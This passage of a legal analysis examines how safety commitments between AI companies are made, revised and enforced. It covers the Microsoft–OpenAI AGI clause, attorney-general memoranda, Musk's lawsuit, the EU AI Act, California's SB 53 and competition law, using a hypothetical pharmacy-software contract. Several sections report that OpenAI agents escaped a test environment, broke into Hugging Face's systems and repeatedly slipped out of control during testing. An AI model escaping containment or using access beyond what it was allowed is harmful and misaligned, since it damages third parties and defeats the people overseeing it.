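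A clause that refers to the law is still less one-sided between two companies than between a company and a government. B does not write pharmacy law, and its reading carries no more official weight than A's. Either company could ask a regulator what the law requires, whereas OpenAI's customer is part of the government that makes and interprets many of the rules in its contract.

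## What happens when companies change their safety commitments?

The fullest public record of a memorandum between two AI companies comes from Microsoft and OpenAI. Between September 2025 and April 2026 they announced a non-binding memorandum, a definitive agreement and an amendment. The definitive agreement contained a safety term, but the companies did not announce whether the amendment kept it.

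### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained the exclusive right to commercialise one of its models for a year. OpenAI said at the time that it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to raise it because building a product would mean changing its focus. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

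*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this limit through OpenAI's later announcements. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the clause would have kept the most powerful systems out of an investor's hands. It was also a commercial term because it determined when OpenAI's main partner would lose its rights.

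The charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes second-hand, the companies had agreed on a different definition in 2023. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is easier to measure, but it has little to do with safety, because a dangerous model that could not earn that much would not count as AGI.

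### From memorandum to amendment

The companies' three-sentence public statement on the memorandum of 11 September 2025 mentions safety only once, in a reference to a "shared commitment to safety" in the last sentence. Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, mentions one more term, under which Microsoft could convert its investments into shares in the company that OpenAI was about to create.

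The definitive agreement followed 47 days later, on 28 October. OpenAI (2025) announced that a panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define the guardrails or name the company responsible for them.

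This was a large change, because the old clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once AGI was reached, while the new one would let Microsoft keep the models with added safeguards.

On 27 February 2026 the companies stated that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. Like the letter of comfort in *Kleinwort Benson*, the statement described the position on that day and was not a promise to maintain that position. The companies announced an amended agreement on 27 April.

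| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, with no mention of AGI |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if earlier | Not mentioned |
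| Expert panel | Verifies any declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |
| "Appropriate safety guardrails" | Apply to models after AGI | Not mentioned |

An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change, which suggests the guardrail term survived. But OpenAI (2026) described the remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. If the companies also deleted the definition of AGI and the panel, the guardrail term could remain in the contract but never take effect, because nothing would determine when its "post-AGI" duty begins.

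### Who can stop an amendment?

Microsoft and OpenAI were entitled to do this because the parties to a contract can change or end it whenever they all agree. English and American law usually requires consideration for a change, and both companies gave some. Microsoft let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company, and OpenAI let Microsoft stop paying it a share of Microsoft's revenue. The companies had already amended their main agreement in 2021 and 2023.

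Outsiders normally cannot stop companies from changing their safety commitments. Someone who regarded the AGI clause as a protection for the public could criticise its removal but could not go to court over it. The main exception is a person with a right to enforce the term, such as a patient who qualifies under England's 1999 Act and has already relied on the term.

Unless their contract requires something more formal, A and B could therefore delete the pharmacist term by email, and the clinics might not find out. Adding "A and B will not change this term without the clinics' consent" would not help much by itself, because A and B could agree to delete that sentence too. The clinics need to sign the agreement or have a right to enforce the sentence themselves.

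### Promises to an attorney general

In the same week as its definitive agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Such a company must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

State attorneys general can also speak for people who would have no say over an ordinary contract. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, obtained much the same safety terms as California did. On safety and security questions, for example, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders'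 financial interests.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) addresses the risk that OpenAI could quietly change its safety commitments. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a model's release, and it draws part of its authority from a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company. Because the two belong to the same group, they could easily rewrite that contract. The memorandum therefore requires OpenAI to send the Attorney General the contract and any material amendment to it, and to give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

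These rights give the Attorney General information but no veto. During the 21-day notice period for major changes, he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the plan. If he objects, he has to rely on his general powers over charities or sue for breach of the memorandum. The memorandum's two parties could also agree to loosen its terms, and a future attorney general may care less about AI safety than the one who signed it.

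Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that opposed the change, called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

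Some evidence has since appeared. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of OpenAI's first ten months or so under the undertakings, but the rest of the review is mostly critical:

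- In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee had heard by then.
- The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time.
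- Kolter was still the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second.

The coalition works from public information, so it cannot tell whether OpenAI has failed to do something or has just not announced it. The California Attorney General is better placed to find out, because OpenAI must make senior people from the for-profit available to his office every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee available twice a year. If OpenAI did miss the October deadline, he could take the matter to court in San Francisco, but the coalition could not do so under the memorandum.

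### Musk's lawsuit over the founding promises

Musk tried to enforce older promises. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He argued that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. The founders had also agreed in early discussions that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but Musk's claims were about OpenAI's structure and openness. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever.

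Musk had no signed agreement containing the two conditions, only emails, conversations and OpenAI's founding documents. He first claimed that these amounted to an implied contract, then dropped that claim in October 2025. He went to trial mainly on the theory that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it.

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that in California a donor can enforce a charitable trust alongside the attorney general, rejecting OpenAI's argument that Musk had no right to do so. This matters when the attorney general decides not to act, as when he declined to join Musk's case. The ruling does not extend to the general public, and very few people have given an AI developer money for a specific charitable purpose.

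Musk then lost because he had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. According to Fortune (2026), the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* likewise says the verdict was about timing, not OpenAI's purpose.

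Musk filed the federal case in August 2024. Under the three-year limit for fraud, his claim was too late if he had discovered the facts, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk argued that he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, because the company had changed in small steps and hidden how far it had gone.

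Gradual change would cause similar trouble for a safety promise. If B first let nurses approve some orders, then let the software approve repeat prescriptions, and finally removed the screen, a clinic might not know which step to sue over or when the time limit for suing began. Requiring B to give written notice of every change would settle both questions.

The case also shows a drawback of relying on private enforcers. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and OpenAI told the court that he was suing to hurt a rival. A donor or competitor with a legal right may use it for reasons unrelated to safety, or give it up in a settlement.

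### Revisions of safety frameworks

A promise in a company's own safety framework is easier to change than one in a memorandum, because no other party has to agree. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and an EU code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the newer one commits OpenAI to less.

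Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stops developing a model further once it reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability in certain fields. The framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers and covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer document contains no promise to stop development. In place of the commitment to work with outside testers, it provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", and it is largely limited to models that OpenAI supplies to others.

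OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, and it paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level for hacking. But in California it faces penalties only for breaking the newer document, not for breaking the framework's more demanding promises.

The Preparedness Framework had also fallen out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the framework since April 2025. It had planned to add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra as critical in cyber operations before adding them. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

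Anthropic has revised its framework too. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A new version in February 2026 no longer made this a firm unilateral commitment, partly because a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on.

A company like B could object to these changes only if its contract incorporated the relevant version of the framework. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit could also object, because its power to halt a release does not depend on the framework. An employee could object too, but could probably do no more than complain or resign.

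### Pledges made by several companies

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies also signed a shared set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored what each company had disclosed against the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

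These scores depend on what companies disclose. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons to say little about security. The results are therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that the companies broke them, and the companies had not promised anyone a way to check.

AI companies signed three more sets of promises in the autumn of 2026: the White House accord, the Dumfries House Principles and the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three, Google signed all but the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed all but the White House accord.

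| Pledge | What the companies promised | Who could object to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The White House, the auditor or the committee |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | The six governments that signed, and the other signatories |
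| Dumfries House Principles, early December | Models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control | The other signatories, and the foundation that drafted the text |

Customers, journalists and advocacy groups can criticise a company that breaches any of these pledges, but no signatory or outsider is known to have a right to sue under the pledges themselves.

The accord has the most detailed arrangements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document under which the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work and reports to an independent committee of the company's board. The committee must make sure the company fixes any problems. So the first person to object to a change would probably be someone the company pays or a member of its own board.

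On 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the safety teams and outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". Both descriptions could be fair, because the companies have accepted fixed dates under an agreement that no court is likely to enforce.

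The dates are still useful because on 1 January anyone can ask Meta or Google to name its auditor, and a refusal would be newsworthy. The quality of the audit is much harder to judge from outside, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor with little access to its models.

Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Without a shared limit, each company can decide for itself when a model is dangerous enough to shut down. A government that signed could complain about a company's decision, but it could not point to an agreed limit that the company had broken.

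The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them. LaCasse says it is unclear whether they are binding. The ten principles are as broad as fairness, prudence and human dignity, so a court would probably struggle to apply them even if the companies had meant them to be binding. A company could also change its conduct considerably without having to withdraw its signature.

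### The case for commitments that companies can revise

Companies have good reasons to keep their safety commitments open to change. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be informative in 2026, and a company that could never amend its framework would be stuck with its early mistakes. Critics of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, complain that the company loosened its promises, but also that it left an old document unchanged for too long.

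The freedom to revise may also lead companies to promise more. OpenAI's two frameworks fit this argument, since OpenAI made broader promises in the one it could change without legal consequences. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI wrote the other framework for particular laws and might have kept it narrow for that reason alone. But B's lawyer could have the same reason to narrow its memorandum.

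A company has the most reason to revise a promise when keeping it is about to hurt the business. A commitment to pause matters only when the company would otherwise continue, and by then it may be under pressure from competitors, investors and staff to carry on. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but the company also had competitors in 2023. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned the rule was mistaken or because the rule had become inconvenient.

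Contracts can reduce this problem by making it harder to weaken a safeguard than to strengthen one. B could be free to add a second pharmacist or a stricter dose limit at any time. To relax the approval rule, B would have to give A and the clinics 60 days' written notice with its reasons and test results, and get the consent of the independent pharmacist who already settles their disputes. The old rule would apply until B had met both conditions.

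Some changes cannot wait 60 days. If a clinic's only pharmacist fell ill, the approval rule could keep patients from getting urgent medicine. The independent pharmacist could allow an exception for, say, 48 hours, with a doctor checking each order and B recording it. The clinics should have the right to enforce this procedure themselves, since A and B could otherwise agree to remove it.

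## Which laws back or override private safety terms?

Two companies can loosen their contract if both agree, but they cannot cancel a duty that a statute places on one of them. Some statutes also give legal force to promises that no contract covers, such as a developer's published safety framework. Competition law, however, can make a safety agreement illegal.

### Who is the provider under the EU's AI Act?

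The AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on its provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. B's medication software would probably be high-risk in the EU, because a medical device that relies on AI is high-risk if it needs an outside body's approval before sale, and software that helps clinicians choose treatment usually does. B is the software's provider because it builds and sells it, while A is the provider only of the model inside it. Punzi and colleagues explain that an integrator like B is ultimately responsible for meeting the high-risk rules, even when it depends on the model's developer for the evidence.

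A company can also become the provider of a system that somebody else built. Under Article 25 of the Act, as enacted in 2024, this happens if the company does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

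For example, a hospital chain might change the purpose of A's office chatbot by setting it up to recommend doses. A would stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate closely with the hospital chain by supplying information, reasonable technical access and other help. A can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A ban on medical use in A's usage policy could therefore protect A, even if the hospital chain had never agreed to the policy. A could hardly rely on such a ban against B, because A knowingly supplies B with a model for clinics.

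### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) comes closest to requiring a contract between A and B. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act.

The Act exempts suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. An open-weight developer may therefore need a written agreement with integrators it doesn't know. Putting the necessary terms and documents into the licence may be the only practical way to make one.

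A signed memorandum could satisfy Article 25(4) if it covered the required assistance. A non-binding memorandum is a doubtful choice because B could not count on getting the help it needs to comply.

The duty also mainly benefits B. A has to tell B how it will help, but Article 25(4) does not require B to promise A that a pharmacist will approve each order, so A still has to negotiate for that term.

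The European Parliament and Council (2026) amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the main high-risk obligations are generally unchanged, but the duties to cooperate along the supply chain are stronger. A client alert on the final text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the cooperation that Article 25 now requires as "structured contractual and operational". Companies that drafted their agreements from the 2024 text should therefore recheck them.

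*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25 is among the high-risk rules, so A and B probably have until August 2028 to make their written agreement.

The Act allows the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. The Office does not appear to have published any yet, and the Commission's procurement clauses serve a different purpose. The Commission has also been preparing guidelines on who is responsible for what along the supply chain.

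Standard terms would matter most to small companies that cannot negotiate their own. The German AI association KIBV (2026) asked lawmakers in March to prevent larger companies from using contracts to push their compliance duties onto smaller providers. The concern is reasonable, but standard terms alone would not solve the problem, because a large provider could decline to use them.

### What A must tell B

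A has a separate duty under Article 53, whether or not B's product is high-risk. As the provider of a general-purpose model, A must prepare and update documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own obligations. It must also include the model's usage policy, its licence and some information about its training data.

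This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of some open-source models are exempt.

B would get useful information this way, but perhaps not the error rate for children's doses, which A may never have measured. A can also withhold trade secrets. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility being split among many companies, particularly for AI agents, which can act for long periods with little supervision.

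Different authorities may also supervise A and B. The AI Office supervises A's model and, under the Omnibus, any AI systems that A or a company in the same group builds on that model. B belongs to a different group, so a national authority would normally supervise its software. If A's model and B's filters both contributed to a dangerous dose, the two authorities would need to share their findings.

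### Why a contract cannot move a statutory role

Suppose the A–B contract makes A "responsible for all compliance with the AI Act". B still sells the medication software under its own name, so it is still the provider. If the software breaks the high-risk rules after August 2028, the authority can fine B, and B cannot use the contract as a defence. But B may be able to recover some of its loss from A for breach of contract, if national law allows a company to pass on a fine.

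The contract can still divide the work. For example, A could run the accuracy tests, and B could use the results in its application for approval. But if A never ran the tests, B would lack that evidence for its application.

Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, point out that a contract clause does not by itself make a company subject to every duty under the Act. A supplier that promises its European customer to "comply with the AI Act" may have to give that customer a lot of paperwork, but the promise does not make it the provider of the customer's system.

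The Act itself gives effect to some private terms. For instance, if a clinic puts its own name on B's software, the Act allows the clinic and B to allocate the resulting obligations by contract. A model developer can also avoid being treated as a provider in the EU by clearly excluding the EU market.

The high-risk rules would support parts of all four A–B terms, but they would not replace any of them.

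| A–B term | What EU law will add | What the contract still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist approves each order | B must design the software so that people can oversee and override it, and clinics must assign competent staff to do so | That the person is a pharmacist and checks every order |
| Patients do not use the model directly | Clinics must follow B's instructions for use | A ban in those instructions, and checks on accounts |
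| B reports incidents | Clinics must tell B about serious incidents, and medical device law requires B to tell the authorities | A report to A, and reports of near misses |
| B tests before each update | B must test before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment | Tests for smaller updates, and access to the old version |

The clinics' duty to follow instructions especially helps A, which has no contract with them. If A gets B to write "for use by clinic staff only" into the instructions, a clinic that opens the software to patients may break the law as well as its contract with B. A regulator can then act against the clinic, although A still cannot sue it.

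### Product liability in the EU

The patient can get better protection before 2028 under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write the directive's rules into national law. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

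The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and a model can be a component of that product. If a defect in the model makes B's software defective, the patient can sue A as well as B. A court deciding whether a product was defective considers how people could foreseeably use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the court also considers the product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

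A has a defence if the defect came from the design of B's product or from B's instructions. In the accident where B removed the approval screen, A would argue that the missing screen made the software unsafe. That argument would be weaker if the model had also begun to recommend dangerous doses much more often than A's documentation suggested. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the whole loss from either one, and the companies settle their shares between themselves.

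A contract cannot limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. B's terms with the clinic might cap damages at one year's fees, and A's terms might disclaim all medical uses, but neither clause would reduce the patient's claim. The caps and indemnities in the A–B contract only affect how the two companies divide the compensation between them. For example, if A were a very small company, the directive would allow B to agree not to recover anything from A for a defect in A's software, and the patient could still claim in full.

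The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. This exemption may protect a volunteer who publishes an open-weight model, but it does not protect a company that sells a product containing the model.

The directive covers injury, certain damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not compensate A for damage to its reputation or make anyone keep a safety promise before an accident. But it gives B a financial reason to keep the screen on. A's own contract claim gives B little reason to do so, because it is worth about $20,000 without agreed damages.

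### State laws on frontier AI

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the AI Act, so the main American statutes on advanced models are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in penalising a developer for breaking its own published rules. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risk.

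A large developer must then follow its framework. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if the developer does not follow the framework, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

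The attorney general can enforce the developer's framework even though no other company signed it, which solves one of the problems with unilateral promises. But the developer still writes it and can promise less, as OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework.

The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A wrong dose for one patient is far below that threshold, so even a developer like A that was large enough for SB 53 to apply would not have to put the pharmacist term in its framework.

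New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could help with the weakest part of the California approach, which is that an attorney general has little way of knowing whether a developer follows its framework.

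The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

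If OpenAI's reading is reasonable, a vague framework gives the developer some protection against penalties, just as "appropriate testing" would protect B in a contract case. But A could negotiate B's wording, whereas California has to rely on the wording the developer chose.

The law's narrow scope mattered again that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, which this attack did not. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

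No court or agency appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 so far. The law also allows limited private enforcement. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models large developers*, an employee who wins a case under its whistleblower protections can recover legal fees. An employee could therefore report a breach of a framework to the state with some protection against retaliation, but could not sue to enforce the framework itself.

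### When is a false safety claim illegal?

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on much older and more general laws than SB 53. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and SB 53 does not appear in the caption. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

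The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with close monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by handing over little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

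If the state wins, a company's safety statements could have legal consequences even when no contract or framework law covers them. The state can ask for an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. These penalties could add up, because a court may count a statement to many people as many violations.

In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint makes ten claims. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and suitable for children while knowing that it was unsafe. This case concerns the finished product, while California's concerns its development, but both states object that what OpenAI did differed from what it told people.

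Private groups can try the same route, though with more difficulty. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with an unfair practice. The groups may therefore have standing, but they will have to prove what they spent and why.

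The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. "We test every model on 3,000 dosing orders" is a factual claim and is deceptive if A has not run the tests, whereas "We care deeply about safety" is probably too vague to mislead anyone. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, unless the company never meant to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it.

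These rules can protect organisations as well as households. In 2024 the FTC settled with Evolv, which it alleged had exaggerated what its AI weapon scanners could detect. The settlement let some schools that had bought the scanners cancel their contracts. That year Texas also settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI for summarising patient records made a severe error less than once in 100,000 cases. Texas considered the figure probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain its accuracy figures more fully.

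The Texas case is a useful comparison for A and B because it involved a similar product and similar customers. If B advertised its software as "pharmacist-checked" after switching off the screen, a state could act without having seen the A–B contract. The FTC, however, usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order, and private parties cannot sue under the federal statute.

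Like negligence liability, deception law can discourage companies from saying anything specific about safety. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reduce this problem by making the largest developers publish something, but most integrators can still say nothing.

### Do these laws reach an unpublished memorandum?

If A and B keep their memorandum confidential and state that it is not legally binding, public law could still apply to it in several ways. None of these would make all four safety terms enforceable promises.

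| Law | How the memorandum could matter | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | If it does not bind A to help B, the companies may lack the written agreement they need | A national authority |
| Product Liability Directive | A court could order A or B to disclose it as evidence | An injured patient |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's published framework relies on it, or it contains a false statement about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general |
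| Deception law | If it misstates a fact, or one company describes it falsely to customers | The FTC, a state or a misled customer |
| Competition law | If it restricts competition, even without binding anyone | Competition authorities and companies it harms |

The most realistic danger for the companies is probably having to disclose the memorandum in a product liability case. The patient could use the pharmacist term to show that both A and B knew unchecked orders were dangerous, even if A could not enforce the memorandum as a contract. If a company defied a court order to hand over evidence, the court would presume that its product was defective.

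B also has some protection against lies in the memorandum. If A writes "we have tested this model on children's doses" but has not, B may have a claim for fraud or misrepresentation. A clause making the memorandum non-binding would not automatically defeat that claim, because the claim is based on a false statement of fact rather than a broken promise. But B would need to prove that it relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

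The laws in the table mostly don't enforce B's promises about its own future conduct. If B honestly intended to use a pharmacist and later changed its mind, it did not deceive A, and none of these laws makes B keep the promise simply because it signed the memorandum. Publishing the memorandum would make enforcement more likely, because customers would see the term and might rely on it, so B's lawyers would presumably advise against publication.

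### Safety agreements between competitors

Competition law can apply to private arrangements that contract law would not enforce. In the EU, companies that agree to restrict competition can be liable even if they call their arrangement non-binding. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 1970 that a "gentlemen's agreement" among quinine producers counted as an agreement. The Commission can fine participants up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. American competition law also covers informal understandings, and a company harmed by an illegal one can claim three times its loss.

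The risk under competition law is greatest when the signatories are rivals. Suppose A and its competitor C agree to share reports of dangerous doses and develop a common test. This would usually be lawful if they don't share prices, customer lists or release plans, and let other developers use the test. If A and C agree that neither will release a new model for six months, they restrict what customers can buy, and a competition authority would be much more suspicious.

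Companies that agree to limit competition for safety reasons might still violate US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided otherwise. An AI developer defending a joint pause would face much the same objection if it argued that competition makes companies careless.

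The comparison isn't perfect, because a pause while companies fix a known fault in a shared software component is narrower than a permanent ban on price competition. American judges may weigh the pause's benefits against its effects on the market. In the EU, an agreement that restricts competition can be lawful if it brings technical or economic benefits, gives customers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. A and C might meet these conditions for a two-week pause with a clear reason, but an open-ended pause would be much harder to justify.

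Safety agreements can also keep standards low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required, although the technology was available. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the arrangement. AI developers could create a similar problem by agreeing to run only a fixed set of safety tests. A common minimum is safer if every company remains free to exceed it.

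Official encouragement doesn't remove the antitrust risk in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known about and approved it. The companies that signed the White House accord would therefore need to be careful about any joint decision they made under it, although the published commitments on auditors and board committees look unlikely to restrict competition.

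### Restrictions on a customer

A has much more freedom when it sets safety terms for B, because B is its customer. American courts judge most such restrictions by their actual effect on competition. A rule that a pharmacist must approve each order has little effect, because B can still set its own prices, sell to any clinic and use a rival's model in another product.

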